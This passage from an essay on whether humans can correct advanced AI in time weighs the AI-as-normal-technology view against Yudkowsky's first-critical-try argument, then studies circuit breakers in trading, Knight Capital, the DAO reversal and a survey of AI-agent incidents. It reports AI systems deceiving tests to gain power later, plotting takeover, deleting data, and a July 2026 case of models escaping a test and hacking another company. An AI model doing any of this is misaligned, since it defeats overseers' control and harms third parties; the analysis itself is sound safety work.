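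Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that new technology spreads slowly. Inventing a method takes time, turning it into a product takes more, and getting people to change how they work takes longer still. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos made little visible difference to productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. They had examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and most used decades-old statistical methods.

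They think this slowness gives people many chances to catch a bad system. Suppose somebody tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience for the failures that get through. People prepare to limit the damage and recover from it, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure and setting up early warning systems. This resembles Collingridge's approach, but it aims to make society better able to absorb mistakes rather than to make each technology easy to abandon.

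The essay leaves out two cases that are very important to Wiener's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, and Wiener's own example of an irrevocable action was nuclear war. They also don't try to say what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today but not superintelligent. Within that world, they do mention that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could misbehave and destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They see this as a reason to prevent any one company from having so much control.

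Their view doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment either. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions made by a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their time supervising AI instead, and they think the risk of errors will discourage companies from giving up too much control. But this deterrent weakens as AI becomes more reliable, because a company that has gone five years without a serious error will find it hard to justify paying its supervisors.

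### Releasing systems step by step

AI developers have used a similar argument to defend releasing their systems. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to very powerful AI is better than a sudden one, in which a company develops AI privately for years and then releases something far beyond anything people have experience with. If a company instead releases a series of increasingly capable systems, it can learn from how people use each one, and governments and other institutions can adapt before the next arrives. OpenAI also accepted that the dangers of release might one day outweigh the benefits, and said it would then change its plans.

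This is a reasonable way to learn about harms that depend on how people behave, which, as Gans argued, are hard to find in laboratories. But whether a step is small depends on both the increase in capability and how long people need to learn from the previous system. If a company releases a new system every three months and people need a year to understand the effects of each, the company will be releasing its fifth by the time they understand the first.

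Yudkowsky and Soares make a more basic objection: people can learn only from releases that didn't kill them, so even a long series of releases is still a series of tests in the first of the pair's two periods. A developer could reply that if the steps are small, the last safe system and the first dangerous one may differ very little. That depends on whether a small increase in capability can greatly change what a system can do or has reason to do.

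### How abruptly does capability become power?

Both sides cite AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky stresses that it surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of play. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this was possible because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and losing does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but they took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe.

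Both could be right about different activities. Breaking into computers is fairly close to Go, because a system can practise on copies of the software and find out immediately whether it has succeeded. Running a government or developing a drug is more like driving, because it requires waiting for real people to respond. A system could therefore gain power quickly in one area and slowly in another. It would then matter how much the system could do with power in only the fast areas, which may be a lot, since society runs a great many things on computers.

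Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions by which people can judge them: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are close to the limit of what is possible at both. The persuasion prediction is hard to test because an experimenter can't ethically cause participants serious harm. In an earlier study, some participants could be persuaded only to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

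Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require power to arrive overnight, although critics often assume it does. His example is the fall of France in 1940. French commanders had left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to send troops. The Germans crossed one unit after another, but France still couldn't learn from the first units and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

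A participant in the discussion describes this as a problem of control, in which a system goes off course faster than the controller can correct it. That is close to the comparison between correction time and the window for intervention. Sienicki and Sienicki write a related quantity as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that matter, and C_control for people's combined ability to understand, limit and interrupt AI systems. The gap between them, G, widens whenever capability grows faster than control. But neither has agreed units, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap doesn't prove control has become inadequate. Similarly, a bridge may still be strong enough after the load on it doubles.

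The more general argument against a sudden loss of control is that a system would have to defeat many separate safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together in only 0.1% of cases. Rost gives a reason to doubt that they are independent. He examines a hypothetical superintelligence with authority over people, and finds that checks such as accountability and the power to contest a decision begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to understand what it is doing. If a single cause defeats all three safeguards, they fail together in up to 10% of cases, which is up to a hundred times as often. This worry is greatest for safeguards that need human judgement. It applies less to physical disconnection, which works just as well when nobody understands the machine.

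### Do lessons carry over from weaker systems?

The best-known objection to the first critical try is that people learn a lot from tries that aren't critical. Several people raised versions of this objection when discussing Yudkowsky's essay. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accused him of sometimes confusing the need to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Sam Marks, another researcher, suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before becoming good at it, which would give researchers chances to study the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith added that people might catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from that.

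Yudkowsky replies that he never denied any of this and that his question is whether people will learn enough. A supporter compares this to a painter asking whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Telling her that selling paintings earns money doesn't answer her question.

A simple calculation shows how both sides can be right. Let t be the probability that a stronger system resembles the tested ones in every way that matters. Then

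risk = t × (risk found in tests) + (1 − t) × (risk if the tests are irrelevant)

Suppose tests show that one weaker system in 1,000 fails dangerously, and that people would put the stronger system's risk at 30% without relevant evidence. If t is 0.9, the risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. The tests have reduced it by about nine tenths, so the critics are right that learning helps. But if further work cut the weaker systems' failures to one in a million, the risk would still be 3.0%, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the stronger system is different. Raising t to 0.99 instead would reduce the risk to about 0.4%.

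A three per cent chance of failure might be acceptable for a new consumer product, but hardly when failure would kill everyone. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of t. One participant in the discussion complains that Yudkowsky's essay contains no argument that could settle how much carries over, which seems fair. His examples show that t can be lower than experienced engineers expect, but they don't show how low it is for AI.

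One of those examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the fuel lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test parts of the probe in a vacuum chamber, but it couldn't reproduce eleven months without gravity. Its engineers knew all the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes. According to Yudkowsky, what they had learned brought them close to success but wasn't quite enough.

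Some projects with only one try do succeed. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years before the fatal update, and a participant in the discussion notes that Germany also had only one try at its attack on France. Yudkowsky agrees that engineers sometimes succeed this way, but he thinks they do it by attempting only what they understand extremely well. He also thinks nobody understands the inner workings of today's AI nearly as well as NASA understood the conditions in space. His pessimism therefore depends at least as much on this claim about present knowledge as on having a single try, and better methods for examining AI systems would weaken his argument.

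Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about such methods. They see an AI that behaves well in tests in order to gain power later as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside the system, use other AI to detect deception, and keep checking after release. Yet one of their own examples shows how a test can mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the hospital software company Epic, seemed very accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already recognised the disease.

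Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why adoption in medicine is slow. The case also resembles what Yudkowsky describes, because the tool passed its tests for a reason that disappeared in use, and this didn't require anyone to intend deception. But people could compare the tool's warnings with what happened to the patients, and nobody could make that comparison after a critical try.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave more unproven than their critics sometimes notice. A Lawfare review of their book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing people, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If an AI with the wrong aims would not succeed, a failure could be terrible and still leave people able to learn from it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that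 even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and circumstances and some may adapt.

### Does adoption stay slow?

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, they had good evidence that people's use of AI lagged behind what it could do. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. O'Reilly quotes a similar example that Narayanan gave later. About a year after companies began releasing models that reason through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day.

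The economic evidence from 2026 still partly supports their view, which the journalist Derek Thompson discussed that May in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), US economic growth had so far been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

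But employment is a poor measure of control, because a company can hand decisions over to AI without dismissing anybody. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did nine years earlier, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Hinton was wrong about jobs, but these figures don't measure how often radiologists overrule the models, which matters more for whether people can still correct them.

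Capability, meanwhile, has grown much faster than these economic figures. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another AI model, which is part of an AI researcher's job. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, the results were as follows:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
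| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with Locus | 44.7% |

Locus is software from the company Intology that organises the model's work. The best score rose about four and a half times in eleven months, though part of the last increase came from Locus rather than from a better model.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that benchmarks measure progress in methods and are weak evidence of usefulness in the real world. This warning is a good one for law or medicine, but it applies less to AI research, where the company that develops a system can use it the same day, without waiting for customers to change their habits or regulators to approve it. The limits on adoption that they describe are therefore weakest where AI could speed up its own development.

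They reply first that they expect AI research to be automated gradually. They also believe that harm comes mainly from using AI in the world, so even very fast progress in the laboratory would leave people time. This second reply became harder to defend in July 2026, when AI models, including an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped an internal test and broke into another company's systems. However, Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, rejects the lesson that AI "went rogue".

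Kapoor and Narayanan's assessment of what AI can do has also changed a little. In a May 2026 post with several colleagues, they criticised Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had published neither the code nor the records that others would need to check the claim. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

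*AI is not normal technology* (2026) raises a different objection, that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, however gradually it spreads. Slow adoption gives people time, but it doesn't limit how much eventually changes or guarantee that people will use the time. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI spreading faster than electricity did.

Slow adoption also doesn't hold back attackers, who don't have to retrain staff or redesign a factory first. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their reply to Thompson, who thinks the risks justify extraordinary government measures, including restrictions on what companies can release. They argue that the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding software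 flaws. Defenders gained at least as much from these tools as attackers did, because defenders had better access to their own systems.

They admit that the early internet was much less orderly than this suggests. For a while attackers had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. Defenders were able to catch up because the attacks left them and the internet largely intact. This is good evidence that people can recover from attacks like these, but it can't show that every future attack will leave them able to recover.

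Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting powerful models would achieve much, since openly available ones are at most a few months behind. They want governments to use those months to protect hospitals, schools, power grids and other poorly defended systems, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If the gap is that short, a government would have to start well before a dangerous model appeared. They say governments have done little of this work so far, and they blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures for making it hard in the United States.

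## Can anyone step in fast enough? Evidence from automated trading

Stock and futures exchanges have for decades had automatic limits like those Narayanan and Kapoor want for AI, and apply them to programs that trade far faster than anyone can follow. Exchanges also time-stamp every trade, so investigators can often establish when a fault began, when somebody noticed it and when it ended. In May 2010, an automatic five-second pause helped end a crash in the American futures market. In August 2012, a faulty program at a large broker went on trading for about 45 minutes even though staff had the power to stop it.

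### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the final joint report by staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It starts the main sequence at 2:32 p.m., when a trader set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

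That is a sensible way to sell a large amount when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but this time it didn't. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold a contract only briefly, and they soon wanted to sell again. According to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry, they sold about 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. to reduce their holdings, but traded about 140,000, a third of all trading in the market. Contracts were mostly passing back and forth, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. The CFTC economist Andrei Kirilenko and his co-authors sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behavior that day and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

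By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused the market for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The pause is meant to prevent a chain of automatic sales. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. A sale that lowers the price to 1,058 may set off a stop-loss order that lowers it to 1,056, which sets off another, and so on. The same staffs' earlier report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), says that CME's software pauses trading when such a chain would move the price more than 6 points, or about half a per cent. During the pause, traders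 can enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders go through, according to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry.

The E-mini market paused automatically that afternoon, and the correction took five seconds without anyone having to understand what was wrong. Criticism in Wiener's sense took somewhere between five months and five years. The final report came out on 30 September, almost five months later. The preliminary report called reconstructing even a few hours of trading an enormous undertaking, because trading took microseconds but data collection was neither standardised nor fully automated. Even the final report didn't settle the explanation. In April 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and manipulation, alleging among other things that he placed thousands of E-mini orders just before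 the crash, planning to cancel them.

The selling program kept running until about 2:51 p.m. and sold its other 40,000 contracts in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. Since the selling had not stopped, the most likely explanation for the recovery is that the pause gave buyers time to come back. But this is one event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause, so we can't be certain that the pause caused the recovery.

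The pause also did much less for shares than for futures. Mary Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index of leading shares reached its low at 2:47 p.m., more than a minute after E-mini trading had resumed. The index was then 9.16% below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger the halt that covered the whole stock market. About 14% of securities fell by 10% or more from their 2:40 p.m. price, and a few traded at one cent. Those trades took place at "stub quotes", prices so unrealistic that the firms posting them never expected anyone to accept them, and such trades continued until nearly 3 p.m. The futures market had a suitable rule, but the threshold for halting the stock market was too high and individual shares had no common rule.

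### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's 2013 order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes what went wrong. Knight did not admit or deny the findings.

The fault lay in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of SMARS's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg would no longer have stopped once the customer's order was filled, but this had no effect while it was switched off.

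In July 2012 Knight added new code to SMARS so that its customers could join a program for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The new code reused a flag, a setting attached to an order, that had previously switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

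On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag began to arrive. From 8:01 a.m. Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. They therefore missed the chance to find the fault in the 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30.

Once the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending out small orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million for each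 minute of the fault.

### Having the power to stop

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened and quickly realized something was wrong, but understanding the problem was much harder. The positions were building up in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, and nobody could quickly tell where these came from. SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept trading while the technical staff looked for the fault.

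Because the trouble had started on the new code's first day, they reasonably but wrongly guessed that this code was at fault. They removed it from the seven servers that had it. Engineers often start with a rollback like this, which returns a system to an earlier state. But the old code, Power Peg, had been harmless only because no order carried the flag that switched it on. Customers' orders now carried that flag, so the rollback activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well, spreading the fault from one server to eight.

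Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS at any moment. Unlike repairing it, this didn't require them to find the faulty part. They only had to know that it was buying and selling billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered, and they knew that, or nearly, within minutes. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident, and that its technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have let down many customers, and it isn't surprising that staff without instructions kept looking for a smaller remedy.

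The Knight case supports Wiener's doubts about the off switch, but justifying a crude stop took much less information than justifying a precise one, and that information was available much sooner. Staff who wait for a diagnosis before stopping the system lose that advantage.

Knight had also had a warning the previous October. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when real trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. It didn't consider whether other systems might send wrong orders for other reasons, and the SEC criticised it for responding to such events only by preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

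### Limits set in advance

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts a process when a measurement crosses a set limit. People choose the limit beforehand, when they have time to think, and they can look for the cause after the halt. During the event, a computer only has to compare the measurement with the limit, so the halt doesn't have to wait for people to understand the problem and decide what to do.

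Knight had already set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions, $6.65 billion in all, had grown at a steady rate over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped SMARS after about 80 seconds, with about 3% of the final position. Almost any limit that could block orders would therefore have prevented most of the loss.

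American regulators had already required this. After the 2010 crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset financial limits. Knight concluded in 2011 that it complied. It later paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* had called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give fast markets time to restore order. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) explains that under this rule a single mistaken trade, or even a mistaken report of a trade, could halt a healthy stock. This apparently happened to Intel, Cisco and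 Citigroup, among others.

Price bands, which exchanges began to phase in during 2013, largely avoid this. The exchanges work out a stock's average price over the last five minutes and refuse any trade too far from it. If the average is $50 and the band is 5%, no trade can take place below $47.50 or above $52.50. A mistaken order to sell at $30 cannot go through at that price. The exchanges pause trading in the stock, normally for five minutes, only if the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

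The price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy it when it is too cheap and sell it when it is too expensive. When many of the shares in the basket have not opened or are paused, traders can't tell what the ETF is worth, so they hold back, and its price falls further. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the prices of many ETFs "appeared to come unhinged from their underlying value", and the rules of 2010 were inadequate. Each pause may have been sensible on its own, but together they removed the information that traders needed to correct the prices.

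There had been signs of this in 2010. The NYSE automatically slowed trading in some stocks, but other exchanges did not, so brokers could send their orders elsewhere. CFTC and SEC staff reported that some people thought this had worsened the falls and others thought it had softened them. ETFs were also affected most that day, making up about 70% of the securities in which exchanges later cancelled trades.

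A limit can also change how people behave before they reach it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. The American market-wide halts did better in March 2020. A 7% fall triggered them on four days, and each time trading resumed without the fall reaching the next limit of 13%. But investors were mostly reacting to real news about the pandemic, so there was no error for the halts to correct.

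This record supports using circuit breakers against sudden faults, on three conditions. The limit has to cover every place the activity can move to, be set some distance from ordinary behaviour, and leave the people who would correct the fault with enough information to do so. The five-second pause of 2010 came close to meeting all three for E-minis, which trade on one exchange.

### Faults that no price limit describes

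The Knight case also shows that a limit helps only if it measures the right thing. The exchanges' pauses for individual stocks were still in force in 2012, but they did not stop SMARS because they were based on prices and the fault lay in quantities. Knight was trading 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC found that in 37 of them the price moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half the trading. A pause in one stock would have left SMARS trading in the others. Knight had its own price limit, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, as the 212 orders were.

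The SEC suggested a different check, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. SMARS was meant only to fill customers' orders, so it should never have bought a million shares for someone who wanted a thousand. This check doesn't depend on prices or on predicting what might go wrong. Many other systems have similar limits that should always hold. A payroll program should not pay out more than the wage bill, and an AI agent asked to tidy one folder should not delete files in another.

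Wiener's objection to failsafe devices still applies in a weaker form, because people can set limits without predicting the cause of a fault, but they still have to guess what it will affect. Knight didn't need to foresee a missed server, but someone there had to see that SMARS might send too many orders. The firm's reviews never considered that possibility.

For some harms, there is no useful quantity to limit. Suppose an AI agent normally deletes up to 20 files a day, and its operator sets a limit of 100. The limit will stop an agent that starts to delete everything, though only after it has deleted 100 files, but it will not stop one that deletes the only copy of a file or sends one confidential message to the wrong person. In trading, a fault usually has to repeat many times to do serious damage, which gives a counter time to reach its limit. Where one action can do the damage, a person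 or another system has to judge that action before it happens.

Pausing must also be safe. It usually is in trading, but a program that controls a ventilator can't simply freeze.

### Oversight under Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge whether a person can repay a loan. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and overrule it. They must also be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

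These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The Act does not list share trading as high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover the two market failures, but they still test the idea behind it.

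Knight had much of what Article 14 requires. People were watching, they saw the abnormal positions at once, and they could have disconnected the system. But their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so a viewer had to remember them to see that an account had exceeded one. The tool also fell behind and showed wrong figures in heavy trading, when Knight most needed it. A regulator could reasonably hold that such a tool fails Article 14, since people could not use it to interpret what they saw.

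More careful staff might not have solved the problem. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer that watched the same instruments. The computer was very reliable, but when it failed to report an event, the people who had it were more likely to miss the event than those who had no computer. Article 14 mentions this tendency to rely too much on automation and requires providers to enable supervisors to stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much, though, because relying on automation usually saves effort.

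Slow trading does not guarantee good supervision either. For three days in June 2010, brokers working at an ordinary pace traded a US Bancorp preferred share at around $80 when it should have been worth around $800. Somebody had credited ten times too many shares to several firms' accounts.

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a supervisor must be able to act. It does call for oversight that matches the system's risks and autonomy, and for providers to build measures into the system where technically feasible. A regulator could read this as requiring automatic limits for systems that act too fast for a person, and that would be the better reading. Otherwise, a provider of something like the 2010 selling program might seem to comply by giving its operator a well-marked stop button and a clear screen, even though the five seconds would be over before the operator had read the screen.

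### Cancelling finished trades

When nobody stops a faulty trade in time, an exchange can sometimes cancel it as "clearly erroneous", meaning it has an obvious mistake in something like the price or the number of shares. A firm normally has to ask for the cancellation within 30 minutes of the trade. After the crash of 2010, the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities.

The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from the security's price just before the worst of the fall. If a share had been worth $40, somebody who sold it for $15.50 got it back, but somebody who sold it for $16.50 lost $23.50. The rules set a minimum threshold of 10% for such events but let the exchanges choose a higher one. According to the Federal Register (2010), market participants found the way the exchanges chose it neither clear nor transparent.

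Any threshold would have hurt someone, because other people had already acted on the cancelled trades. Suppose a trader bought the share for $15 and sold it for $25 as the price recovered. If the exchange cancels only his purchase, he owes a share that now costs $40, and his $10 profit becomes a $15 loss. Cancellation can therefore make the next crash harder to stop, because traders who expect it have a good reason not to buy.

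In September 2010 the exchanges agreed to clearer rules for cancelling trades, which left them less discretion. Under these rules they cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to bear the loss on all the others. This was fair to the people on the other side of those trades, who had traded at plausible prices and could not have known that a program had made a mistake. It also left the loss with the firm that could have prevented the fault.

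An exchange may still be able to cancel trades that its rules treat as final. On 23 July 2010 the NYSE announced that the mispriced US Bancorp trades would stand, because its deadline for cancelling them had passed weeks before. Four days later it filed a new interpretation of its rule, under which the three days of trading could count as a single event that was not yet over, and said that it would cancel all the trades. Reversing them depended on the exchange's willingness, because they were entries in records that it and the brokers controlled, and it could identify the parties, who had to accept its decision.

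## Can a completed action be undone?

A blockchain, unlike the New York Stock Exchange's records, is a ledger designed so that nobody can reverse an entry. Thousands of computers keep matching copies of it and accept only changes that follow agreed rules. Yet in July 2016, users of the Ethereum blockchain reversed a theft of about 3.6 million ether, its currency, worth roughly $50 million at the time.

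### The DAO

In June 2016 an attacker stole ether, Ethereum's currency, from The DAO, an investment fund with no employees. A program on Ethereum held the investors' money and paid it out according to their votes. By then the fund had more than 18,000 investors and about 11.5 million ether. Investors who wanted to leave could move their share into a new fund with the same rules, but the program moved the share before it set their balance to zero. On 17 June the attacker used a second program to repeat the request before the first program set the balance to zero, so The DAO paid out the same share over and over.

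The rules for new funds then prevented the attacker from spending the ether immediately. A new fund could pay nothing out for about four weeks, and after that any payment needed a proposal and a further period of debate. The wait was meant to give other investors time to join.

Ethereum's developers had time to discard a flawed first plan, under which the network's computers would refuse any transaction that touched the stolen ether. They dropped it after researchers found that an attacker could exploit this rule to clog the network at almost no cost. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the people running the network switched to a version of the ledger that moved the ether to a new program, from which investors could withdraw it. The change moved only the disputed ether and left everybody's other transactions since 17 June in place.

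Without the wait, the attacker could have sold the ether within minutes. Recovering it would then have meant taking it from people who had paid for it, as with the cancelled trades of 2010.

Some users refused to switch and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. They objected that such a ledger is valuable because nobody can rewrite it, and that a majority able to reverse one transfer can reverse any transfer it dislikes. Under the DAO's terms, the code also took precedence over any description of it, and the code had allowed the withdrawals. On this view, investors had accepted the risk of a faulty program and wanted everyone else to change the rules once they lost money.

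The objection is right that a power to undo can be misused, since people could confiscate money by the same method they used to return it. But such reversals did not become routine. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that other people's accounts depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Proposals to release it by changing Ethereum's rules failed. This should reassure people who feared that the majority would keep rewriting the ledger, but it also means that victims can't count on a rescue even when one is technically possible.

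### What 695 incidents record

AI agents now delete files, spend money and change other people's records, and the outcome often depends on whether someone can reverse these actions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) examined 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They defined "agent" broadly, including chatbots as well as systems that act on their own.

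They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched by product name, by the label "agentic" and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which left 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They then excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure in dealings with people. They also screened 280 of the records their searches had missed and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the searches missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category.

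Two of the researchers defined 12 kinds of failure from a random sample of 200 incidents, revising the definitions more than sixteen times. They rated autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent went ahead on its own between the points where a person was involved. To test the coding, both researchers independently categorized 139 incidents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure.

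Three of the 12 kinds are most relevant to correction. The percentages are shares of the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents, and one incident can count under several kinds.

| Kind of failure | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention: people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) |
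| Intervention or handoff failure: somebody tried to stop the system or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 25 (5.5%) | 17 (7.0%) |
| No effective repair: people could not undo the action, correct the result or get a proper remedy | 42 | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (8.3%) |

The first row shows that lack of time is much more common where agents act alone, which looks like strong support for Wiener. However, Wang and colleagues warn that the counts describe publicly reported failures, not how often failures happen, and they draw no conclusion from the differences. The collections probably contain too many severe cases and too few that companies caught internally. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, so newer products and different reporting could explain part of the gap. Nobody knows how many sessions with agents ended without trouble, so the risk can't be calculated.

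Not all of the 42 cases without effective repair were irreversible harms. In one, Microsoft's Copilot falsely said a German journalist had committed crimes that he had only reported on. Microsoft could still change the system producing the harm, and it removed the statements, but they came back three days later.

### A copy the agent cannot destroy

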